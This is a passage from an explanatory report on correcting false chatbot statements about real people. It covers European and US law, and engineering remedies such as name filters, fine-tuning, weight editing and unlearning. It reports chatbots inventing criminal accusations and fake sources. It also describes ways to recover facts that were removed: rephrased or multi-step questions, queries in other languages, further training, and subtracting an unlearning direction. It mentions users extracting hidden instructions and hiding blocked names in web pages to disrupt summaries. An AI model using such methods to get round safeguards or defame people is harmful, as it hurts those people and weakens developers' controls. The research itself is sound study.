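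None of these tests was designed for fabricated statements. The Board asks whether someone can extract training data from a model, but the murder story was never in the training data. The weights only made the story a likely answer to a question about Holmen. Holmen doesn't have to win this dispute, because even the Hamburg authority accepts that people have rights over outputs. The dispute matters mainly for his request that OpenAI "fine-tune" the model. A regulator that shared Hamburg's view could still order OpenAI to stop producing the story and let the company choose the method.

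### noyb's two complaints

noyb filed its first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of a public figure it did not name. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and when he asked OpenAI to stop this, the company replied that it was impossible. It also didn't disclose which data had led to the date or where they came from, so the complaint covered his right of access as well as accuracy. noyb asked the authority to investigate, to make OpenAI answer the access request and follow the GDPR, and to impose a fine.

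noyb said at the time that OpenAI had offered only one technical option, which was to block prompts containing his name, and that this would have hidden everything about him. OpenAI described much the same method to the Garante as its fallback when it can't correct an error. It may have hesitated to use it for Schrems because he is well known and the public has an interest in reading about him.

noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records the slow progress of a complaint about an error that OpenAI could have checked against a passport. In May 2024 the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. OpenAI answered the access request in June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone, and by 20 January 2025 it had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's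 Data Protection Commission. The complaint was still pending in December 2025, over a year and a half after noyb filed it.

noyb filed Holmen's complaint in Norway on 20 March 2025. He had already written to OpenAI, which sent what noyb calls a "template-answer". The complaint relies on the accuracy principle alone. Besides deletion and fine-tuning, noyb asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation and for notice to anyone who had received the output, and it suggested a fine. It also pointed out that the original conversation was still online, so newer versions of ChatGPT hadn't removed the problem entirely.

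In much of the complaint, noyb tried to keep the case out of Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company whose data processing affects several EU countries deals with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU office. noyb argued that the rule should not apply, because OpenAI made its decisions about ChatGPT in the United States. It had found only 22 employees of the Dublin office on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support. It suspected that OpenAI had opened the office to benefit from the Irish regulator's "protection by inaction".

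The attempt failed. The Irish authority had become the lead regulator by 30 June 2025, according to noyb's log of the case. Meyerdierks and Jansen reported that it was still handling the complaint in October 2026.

The Irish authority's decision is hard to predict. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its September report on five years of supervising AI, groups its observations under six headings, including transparency, legal basis and children, but not accuracy. This is weak evidence of the authority's priorities, because the report covers supervision and not individual complaints. Other regulators can also object to an Irish draft decision. After they objected in a case about WhatsApp, the European Data Protection Board made Ireland raise the fine, which came to €225 million (PPC Land, 2026).

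Holmen could sue in Norway without waiting for the Irish regulator. The one-stop-shop rule applies only to regulators, and the GDPR lets people sue a controller where they live. The court could order a correction and award damages, but he would have to pay for a lawyer and might lose.

### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first European regulator to act against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing data about people in Italy, partly because of inaccurate outputs. On 11 April it suspended the order on the condition that OpenAI make a list of changes. One was to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a tool to have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction, but that people could send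 requests by email or through an online form.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The fine covered five failings: OpenAI had not reported a data breach to the Garante, had not identified a legal basis for training before launch, had told people too little about its use of their data, had not checked users' ages, and had not properly carried out an earlier information campaign.

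No part of the fine was for inaccuracy. The Garante considered the legal question far from resolved and noted that OpenAI was still changing its safeguards, so it classified the alleged breach as continuing. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become its recognised European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante therefore referred the accuracy charge to the Irish data protection authority and kept only the breaches it regarded as complete before that date.

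The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026. Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case once OpenAI had a base in Ireland. She relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board said that pending proceedings move to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, but she found no legal basis for the distinction. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken any of the substantive rules.

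*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, warns that the judgment may mean no regulator can punish some conduct. The Italian regulator, the Garante, can no longer punish breaches that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, and it isn't clear that the Irish regulator can either. This problem is less likely to affect the accuracy charge, because the Garante thought that breach was still going on in 2024, and the Irish regulator can certainly examine outputs from after February that year.

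In a notice on its website, the Garante describes its decision as "temporarily removed" following the judgment.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that would amend parts of the GDPR. The proposal would not change the accuracy principle or the right to rectification, so Holmen's claim would be essentially the same.

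Two of the changes could matter indirectly:

- The Commission wanted to write into the law that information is not personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. This wouldn't affect an output that contains Holmen's full name, but developers might use it to argue that their models' weights contain no personal data.
- The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. That would make it harder to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful. In exchange, people would get an unconditional right to object to this use of their data.

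A controller with a lawful reason to process personal data must still keep it accurate, so neither change would make a false output legal. The text may still change before it becomes law. In September 2026 noyb attacked a leaked proposal from Ireland, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, saying it put AI companies' profits above Europeans' fundamental rights.

### The nearest American rules

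The United States has no general law requiring companies to keep personal data accurate, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit and background reports. An agency that prepares these reports must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". When someone disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. The law combines a general duty of care with a right to correction, much as the GDPR does.

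The American Fair Credit Reporting Act has already been applied to errors much like those AI models make. TransUnion, a large American credit agency, compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and put an alert on the file of anyone who matched. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such an alert. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same problem. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to another business could claim damages in federal court for the false alerts. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. Holmen would probably fail for the same reason, so on this point the Act is closer to defamation law than to the GDPR.

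The act also covers only agencies that collect or evaluate information about people to supply reports for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance or jobs. A background-check company that used a language model to write its reports would clearly have to comply. The developer of a general chatbot would say that it supplies no such reports, and OpenAI's terms forbid users to make hiring or lending decisions about a person based on outputs. Such terms may not be enough if a company knows that customers ignore them. Spokeo, a website that sold profiles of people, said that it was not a reporting agency, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of marketing the profiles to recruiters. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle in 2012.

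If the act applies, Section 230 may not protect the company. In Henderson v. Source for Public Data (2022), the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states allowed claims over a website that had allegedly replaced official criminal charges with its own misleading summaries. The court did so partly because the company behind the website had contributed to the inaccuracy. An AI-written summary of a criminal record could raise the same issue.

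California comes closer to the European approach. Its residents have been able to ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information since 2023. An amendment that took effect in 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which is nearly the opposite of Hamburg's view. But California's law excludes much publicly available information, and it is uncertain how the law treats a claim that a model made up.

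At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the agency had sent to OpenAI. The agency wanted to know whether the company had harmed people's reputations. It asked for details of complaints about false or disparaging statements, the steps OpenAI had taken in response, and any research on how well users understood that outputs could be unreliable. Some Republicans in Congress questioned whether the agency should police defamation, which state courts normally handle.

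The inquiry seems to have produced no finding on false statements. Even a finding against OpenAI would not have given the people those statements were about a right to sue, because only the FTC can enforce the underlying statute.

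## What correcting a model takes

If the Irish regulator orders OpenAI to correct the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the company's engineers will have to either add safeguards around the model to catch or prevent the false statement, or change the model itself. Adding safeguards takes little time and few resources, while changing the model is harder to target precisely and harder to check.

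| Method | What the developer changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name or phrase | A filter between the model and the user | Very little |
| Adding an instruction | Text that the model receives along with the user's question | Very little, plus some computing for each answer |
| Retrieving sources first | The documents that the model processes before it answers | A search and more computing for each question |
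| Further training | Many of the model's weights, using examples of better answers | Writing the examples, computing time, and testing the whole model again |
| Editing the weights | A small, chosen part of the weights | Little computing per fact, but the same testing |
| Unlearning | Many of the weights, using examples of what the model should stop producing | About the same as further training |
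| Full retraining | All the weights, from the beginning | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models |

### Asking OpenAI for a correction

Anyone can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, with or without an account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lists what to send: the personal details that appear, links to the chats containing them, precise reasons for removing them, and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Factors include whether the person has a public role, how old the information is, and whether it concerns a crime.

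Nearly all of these factors favour Holmen. But OpenAI warns that it judges accuracy from what the person sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so he would have to supply evidence that there was no murder. The bookkeeper from the earlier examples would have more trouble with the form, because the chat that lost her the job is in the employer's account and she has no link to it.

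The form offers removal, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) also lets people request a correction. OpenAI commits only to considering the request "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". The GDPR's right to rectification has no exception for technical capability.

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. The company completed 75,560 of them at least in part, in less than 72 hours on average. These figures cover every kind of user data, so they don't show how many people complained about a false output or what OpenAI did for them. The only reason for refusal that OpenAI mentions is failure to verify an account, which suggests that many requests were about things like a misspelled name in a user's profile.

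### Blocking a name

At the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) describes how it would start an answer, stop partway, delete the text and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Typing the name anywhere in a prompt also ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the same thing happened when ChatGPT was asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Since that prompt didn't contain the name, the filter must have been checking the model's output as well.

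Five other names had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* traces some of them to complaints. Hood had threatened to sue, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false claim about him. Turley had publicly accused ChatGPT of defaming him, but told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to use the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies the internet, had made no request and did not know why his name was on the list.

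Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the filter was meant for, if any. Techdirt's best guess was that it was meant for a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant who used the name. OpenAI said only that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it removed the block within days.

A block on a full name affects everybody who shares it. While ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, a job seeker with that name could not have used it to polish a signed cover letter, and a student could not have asked about the historian's books. Li Xiaoliang has made the same complaint about Baidu's chatbot on behalf of his namesakes. The block on Zittrain stopped ChatGPT from discussing a leading scholar of internet regulation. Entrepreneur also reports a theory from the technology site Ars Technica that blocked names would give attackers a new way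 to interfere with ChatGPT. A website owner might, for instance, hide a blocked name in a page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

Once OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT answered that "David Mayer" could refer to several people and asked for more detail, which would have been a better response from the start.

The filter also did not change the model. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that the filter affected only OpenAI's own ChatGPT apps, not the API that other companies use to build the same models into their products. If OpenAI blocked Holmen's name this way, another company's app running on an OpenAI model could still produce the murder story.

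A narrower filter would block an output only if it contained both Holmen's name and the accusation, as in Eugene Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal. Anyone else with his name could then use ChatGPT normally. But a filter that looked for "murder" would miss "he took his sons' lives", as well as most accusations in Norwegian. It would also block the true statement that ChatGPT once falsely accused him of murder. A second model that checked the meaning of each answer about him could catch more rewordings and let the true statement through, though it would sometimes be wrong too. For someone with a rare name and one serious accusation against him, this kind of filter is probably the best remedy available at short notice.

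### Instructions and retrieved sources

Instead of deleting an answer, the developer can add hidden text to the user's question, such as "You have no reliable information about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, so say that." Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tested this type of method on a small Microsoft model, Phi-3 Mini, which was supposed to behave as if it knew nothing about ten famous people. They asked each question in several wordings and counted a fact as remembered if any wording produced it. The added text cut the share of remembered facts only from 78.6% to 67.9%. Accuracy on related questions that the model was still supposed to answer fell further, from 60.8% to 38.8%.

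Today's large models follow instructions far better than Phi-3 Mini, and would probably do well on the simple question of who Holmen is. But each question can't include a list of everyone who has ever complained, so a developer would have to add the instruction only when Holmen's name comes up. That wouldn't help if a user asked which father from Trondheim killed his sons. The instruction should also avoid mentioning murder, because users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions.

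Retrieval gives a model facts to use instead of prohibiting it from making a statement. Searching the web before answering works well for an out-of-date job title or any other fact that a reliable page states correctly, and it doesn't require changing the model's weights. The answer can change whenever the pages or the product change, as happened with the AI Overviews in the Munich case.

A search finds little or nothing about most private people, so retrieval doesn't help if the model then guesses. Holmen has a different problem, because his complaint made the news. Most pages about him now contain his name next to the word "murder", and a summary that drops "falsely" would repeat the accusation. The false story can also reappear whenever the product answers without searching.

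### Further training

To do the fine-tuning noyb requested, OpenAI would write dozens of questions about Holmen, pair each with a suitable answer, and continue training the model until it gave such answers reliably. In the complaint over Max Schrems's birth date, noyb wanted ChatGPT to tell users it didn't have the data instead of repeatedly giving a wrong date, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*. Fine-tuning can teach a model to respond that way about one person, such as Holmen, but the model may also decline questions about other Norwegians.

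A model may also still accept the old answer after further training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes models that had learned an updated fact this way. They gave the new answer to an open question, but when shown the old and new answers and asked whether each was correct, a model could accept both. A fine-tuned ChatGPT might therefore decline to say who Holmen is and still answer yes when a neighbour asks whether he went to prison for murder. The experiments used real facts that had changed, so an invented story might not persist in the same way.

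### Editing the weights

Editing methods are meant to change one fact in a model and leave everything else alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Schrems's birth date is a better example for editing than the false claim that Holmen committed murder, because the wrong date can be replaced with the correct one.

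A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains large grids of numbers called matrices. ROME treats one of these matrices, W, as a memory that turns a "key" (a list of numbers representing the subject) into a "value" (a list of numbers carrying facts about the subject). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the procedure, which for Schrems would go like this:

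1. Run text containing "Max Schrems" through the model and record the numbers that enter W at the end of his name. This is his key, k\*.
2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete "Max Schrems was born on" with the right date when v\* replaces W's normal output.
3. Add a correction Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*.

The correction has the form Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (uᵀk\*). The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one W produces now. The list u is a version of the key, adjusted to overlap as little as possible with the keys of other subjects. Multiplying Δ by k\* gives exactly this gap, so the date changes. Multiplying Δ by the key of a subject that hardly overlaps with u gives a result close to zero, so the model's output for that subject stays nearly the same.

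Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool, not a practical way to maintain a model. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so a model edited to give Schrems's birthday may still not name him when asked who was born that day. They also warned that even after a successful edit, a model "will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence". This is serious for Holmen, because a model that no longer produces the murder claim might produce a fraud conviction instead.

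The obvious edit, that Holmen did *not* murder anyone, could strengthen the model's connection between Holmen and murder. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on questions with the opposite meaning to the edit, for example by pairing an edit containing "not" with a question without it. A model that had learned the edit's meaning should have stopped giving the word in the edit. The tests suggested that much of the apparent success of editing came from shortcuts, with models linking the subject to the word regardless of the "not".

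The effects of repeated edits also accumulate. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (Anand, 2026) made 1,000 edits, one after another, to a seven-billion-parameter model. With the most cautious method, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was unchanged to four decimal places. But Anand also tested the model on facts that had not been edited, giving it passages that contradicted what it had learned and measuring how strongly it favoured its own answer over the passage's. This preference varied a lot from fact to fact before the edits, and the spread was 36% smaller afterwards. Anand interprets this as a loss of the ability to distinguish reliable documents from unreliable ones. A developer that edited its model for every complainant could therefore make the model's web search less reliable for all users.

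Three of the five combinations of model and editing method that Anand tried fell to the level of random guessing on MMLU, even though the standard check of whether each edit had worked still showed 100% success.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to leave a model as if it had never seen certain data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this, using 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget a few. Because the authors don't exist, a second model trained without the forgotten ones shows what success would look like. None of the methods tested in the paper came close to matching that second model.

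Most methods use two sets of examples: a forget set, with questions the model should no longer answer, and a retain set, with questions it should answer as before. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = λF × forget loss + λR × retain loss

The simplest forget loss rewards the model for making the old answer less likely. This reward has no limit, so training keeps changing the model after it has forgotten the fact. Singh and colleagues used this loss to make a small Llama model forget facts about five historical topics. The model forgot all of them, but its score on the retain set fell from 60.1% to zero, and its MMLU score fell to 23.4%, slightly below random guessing.

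The paper's own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer each forget question with "No idea" instead. The forget loss measures how far the model's predicted words are from that phrase, and the retain loss measures how far its predictions on other questions have moved from those of the original model. Both use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities that can't exceed a fixed maximum. At the start of training, when the model gives "No idea" almost no probability, the forget loss changes the weights only slightly. The more common Kullback-Leibler divergence changes them most at that point and does damage that later training doesn't repair.

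With JensUn, the share of the historical facts that the model could still produce fell from 76% to zero, while the model's retain score fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. Facts about real people were harder to remove. After unlearning the ten celebrities, Phi-3 Mini could still produce 6.1% of the tested facts, and its accuracy on related questions had dropped from 60.8% to 42.4%. With twenty celebrities, the share it could still produce rose to 16.9%, which is discouraging for a company that may receive thousands of requests.

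JensUn could be applied to Holmen's case quite easily, since it needs only the questions and the phrase "No idea", without a document to forget. Singh and colleagues mention in a footnote that developers might want to unlearn incorrect outputs too. But the usual standard of success wouldn't make sense for Holmen, because a model trained on no text about him might still generate the false murder story.

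### How removed facts come back

#### Rephrasing

A model trained not to answer a question may still answer it when it is reworded. When Singh and colleagues tested models with nine paraphrases instead of one wording, the measured share of retained facts about celebrities rose by 6 to 28 percentage points, depending on the unlearning method. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered removed facts better than direct questions did. In Holmen's case, such a question might be "Which prison was the father of the boys in the pond sent to?"

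#### Other languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models invented and real facts in one language, removed them in that language, and then asked about them in up to 173 others. They measured how much of the access that training had created was left. In the original language, all three unlearning methods removed at least 97% of it on average. When both the question and the answer were in another language, the results were much worse:

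| Unlearning method | Share of other languages in which at least 90% of access was gone | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 71% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 30% | 49% |
| RMU | 18% | 75% |

A model that has unlearned a fact in one alphabet could still produce it in another. In one example, a model unlearned a fact through Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but when the same question was in the normal Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

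*Multilingual Amnesia (2026)* also found that unlearning in one language mostly affects only that language, with some transfer between similar ones such as English and French. OpenAI could therefore remove the murder story in English while the model still produces it in Norwegian, the language his neighbours are most likely to use. Unlearning in every language at once is possible, but it did more damage to other knowledge in the experiments by Skow and colleagues.

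Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning had barely changed the models' early and middle layers, where questions in different languages have similar representations. It had mostly changed the later layers, which produce the words. They calculated the direction of that change from the unlearning of information about *other* authors and subtracted it while the model was running. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in one model and 90% in another. The models appear to have kept the facts but learned not to output them.

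#### Further training

Developers keep training their models after release, for reasons that have nothing to do with complaints. Singh and colleagues trained their unlearned models on unrelated material and retested them. The share of unlearned facts that the model could produce rose from 2% to 51% after GradDiff and from 1% to 40% after a method using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It rose only from 12% to 14% after RMU, which did very badly across languages in the other study, and from zero to 3% after JensUn.

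*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era (2026)* reports worse results against deliberate attempts to undo the removal. None of the methods it tested withstood them, and after 200 training steps nearly all of the removed knowledge about dangerous biology had returned. It also gives a practical remedy for developers that still control the weights, who can save the removal as an update and reapply it with little compute after each round of training.

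Some of these tests may exaggerate how much information was left in the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive (2025)* argues that the extra training can itself add information, so the model may be learning the fact again rather than remembering it. This objection is strong when the extra training covers related material, weaker when the material is unrelated, and doesn't apply to the translated questions, which involve no training.

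All of this research concerns facts that models had actually learned, and most of the models were far smaller than those behind ChatGPT. An invented story might be easier to suppress because it was only one of several likely guesses, or harder because the tendency to guess about unknown people is spread throughout the model.

### Retraining from the beginning

Skow and colleagues call retraining a model without the unwanted data the strongest possible remedy, though typically impractical. It would work if the model had learned a false accusation from a newspaper article, because the developer could leave the article out. It might not help Holmen, because the murder story was never in the training data, and removing the few true pages about him would leave the retrained model with even less information about him.

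It would also be a bad remedy for Brian Hood and Martin Bernklau, because it would mean deleting the accurate articles that show Hood was the whistleblower and Bernklau was the reporter. New models tend to make fewer errors, so an accusation may disappear when the developer replaces the old model. But the new model can produce other false accusations, and the developer has to retest every earlier correction.

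### How many tests would show that it worked?

Suppose OpenAI changes its model and then asks about Holmen 300 times, in varied wordings, without seeing the murder story once. If each prompt independently has a chance p of producing the story, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.0099. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model repeats the story less than about 1% of the time. A 1% rate would still produce about 1,000 repeats in 100,000 queries.

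Few private people will ever be the subject of 100,000 queries, but even if only 20 people asked about Holmen in a year, a 1% failure rate would mean an 18% chance that at least one of them got the false story. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 100,000, OpenAI would need about 300,000 test answers with no failures. OpenAI could afford that for one complainant, since a computer can send the prompts and another model can check the answers, but the cost would grow with thousands of complainants and a new model to test every few months.

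A model can also pass a test after a correction that had no effect. If it made the false statement in only one of every 200 answers before the correction, there is a 22% chance that 300 answers from the unchanged model would all omit it. The accusation against Mark Walters did not reappear the next day, although he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. A developer should therefore measure how often the statement appears both before and after the correction.

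The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what people will ask. Testing the model with three hundred English questions reveals almost nothing about how it answers Norwegian ones. A regulator checking OpenAI's work would want to know which prompts and languages were tested, whether web search was on, and which version of the model answered.

### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

The discussion so far applies to models that the developer still controls. Google's Gemma models are different because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computer.

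In autumn 2025, someone asked Google's Gemma model whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. According to TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, the output described a state trooper who had supposedly accused her, during a 1987 state senate campaign, of pressuring him to get her prescription drugs and of "non-consensual acts". Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive that none of it was true, and that even the year was wrong because her campaign was in 1998. The output also included links to news articles that, according to Digital Watch's *Google removes Gemma AI model following defamation claims*, did not exist.

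Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Google kept the model available to software developers through its API and said it had never meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions. Senator Marsha Blackburn responded to the removal by calling Gemma's "so-called 'hallucinations'" dangerous in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), which her office published on 3 November.

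The withdrawal probably reduced the number of ordinary people who would ask Gemma such a question, but it did not correct the model. Copies that people had already downloaded would still produce the accusation as often as before. Google can't add a filter or an instruction to those copies, because both run outside the weights, on the operator's computer. It could publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

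Even a corrected version might not stay corrected. People often download open models to train them further for their own purposes, and further training brought the removed facts back in experiments by Singh and colleagues. Someone with the weights can also use Xiang and colleagues' method for recovering suppressed facts, which recovered 90% of them in a Gemma model.

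## How liability and correction duties change what developers build

A developer can reduce false statements about people by making its model more accurate or by having it answer fewer questions. The law mostly treats the two alike, because people don't sue when a chatbot declines to answer. Companies choose between them largely on cost, and liability changes those costs, sometimes in ways that favor declining to answer when improving accuracy would be better.

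### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, trace false statements to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by picking up patterns, such as those in spelling. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can only give the right one if the training text contained it. The paper proves, under simplified assumptions, that a newly pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, because a large share of one-off facts is a sign that many similar facts are missing altogether. This holds even if the training text contains no errors, and it is a problem for private people, since most facts about them appear once or never.

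Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can always decline to answer. But developers choose and advertise models by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit that could be lower than the score for an answer with errors.

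Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour the less reliable one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with results from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got over three quarters of its answers wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors.

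### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away c points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − c(1 − p).

Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, loses c for a wrong one, and scores 0 for declining. If its chance of being right is p, answering is better than declining when p > c/(1 + c). With no penalty (c = 0), the model should always guess. With c = 1 it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 9 only if it is more than 90% likely.

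Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for an error might reflect its likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. Courts measure that harm in defamation cases, though slowly and one case at a time. A wrong birth date would rarely lead to damages, while an invented conviction might cost the developer a large sum. Liability therefore raises c most for the statements that hurt people most, so the developer has reason to require much more confidence before its model accuses someone of a crime.

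A legal penalty affects the model only indirectly, because a judgment arrives years after the output and engineers then have to turn it into a training signal or a filter. Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer isn't enough either. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty in each question to four leading models of late 2025. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

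### Four liability rules compared

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 serious false accusations against private people in a year, each of which does $2,000 of harm on average. The developer has three options:

- It can leave the model as it is.
- It can spend $600,000 a year on checking accusations against sources and training the model to decline when it is unsure. This prevents 900 of the 1,000 accusations.
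- It can make the chatbot refuse all questions about private people. This prevents every accusation but loses $1 million in revenue.

All the numbers in this table are invented. They show what each option would cost the developer per year, including damages, if everyone it owed money to collected in full. The figures for liability after notice are based on one in ten of the people accused finding out and complaining, and on a cost of $200 to block an accusation.

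| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability | Liability after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Check and decline when unsure | $600,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 | about $600,000 |
| Refuse all questions about private people | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

With no liability, the cheapest option is to do nothing, and the people accused bear the whole $2 million of harm.

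Under strict liability the developer pays for all the harm it causes, so checking becomes the cheapest option. Negligence has the same effect if courts expect a careful developer to check, but a developer that checks then owes nothing to the 100 people the model still accuses. Negligence also has this effect only if claimants can prove what a careful developer would have done. Mark Walters offered no such evidence, and if other claimants can't either, a negligence rule costs developers little more than no liability at all.

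If developers are liable only after notice, their cheapest option is to leave the model alone and block the statements people report. Blocking keeps the model from repeating those statements to users, but most of the harm in this example comes from statements that the people accused never hear about, or hear about too late. The rule works much better for an AI Overview that thousands of people may see, because a quick block prevents most of the damage.

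Refusing to answer is never the cheapest option in the table, but it would be under strict liability if each false accusation also cost the developer $3,000 in legal fees. The 100 accusations that remain after checking would then cost $500,000 instead of $200,000, bringing the total for checking to $1.1 million, while refusing would cost only $1 million. If chatbots stopped answering, users would lose far more than the developer, because they would also lose true answers, such as whether an electrician has a licence. The developer has no reason to count that loss beyond its own lost revenue.

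### What a disclaimer does to the incentive

Most people whom a chatbot accuses will never collect damages. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh quotes Goldberg, a leading tort scholar, who thinks a job applicant has a strong claim if they can prove that an employer acted on a hallucination. Goldberg says someone faces "an uphill battle" if they only hear from a friend that a chatbot produces a false accusation about them and can't show who else has seen it.

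Disclaimers reduce the expected payout further. If a disclaimer defeated 80% of claims in the strict liability example (without the legal fees), leaving the model alone would cost $400,000 and checking would cost $640,000, so the developer would go back to letting the model guess. Checking would still prevent $1.8 million of harm, but it would save the developer only $360,000 in damages, less than the $600,000 spent on the checking itself.

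The threshold for answering changes in the same way. If damages were the only penalty for errors and made c equal 9, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A disclaimer costs almost nothing to display, and one that defeated eight out of nine claims would reduce c to 1, so the model should then answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

Courts haven't gone this far. The disclaimers in Walters were only part of the reason OpenAI won, and Goldberg agrees with Volokh that a disclaimer doesn't defeat liability outright. But he expects prominent disclaimers to make judges and some juries sceptical that the output caused any harm. A developer avoids liability whether the claim fails on causation or on meaning.

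If courts ignored disclaimers completely, developers would have one less reason to warn users, though they would still have others, such as consumer law and the wish to keep customers. Courts would do better to give weight only to warnings that depend on the answer, such as a message that the model found no reliable source about the person, because a developer can't truthfully show that message without checking.

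### More truthful or only quieter

Developers can respond to liability in several ways, and a fair test of each is whether it makes the model more truthful by removing mostly false statements. Removing true and false statements alike only reduces the model's output.

#### Better grounding

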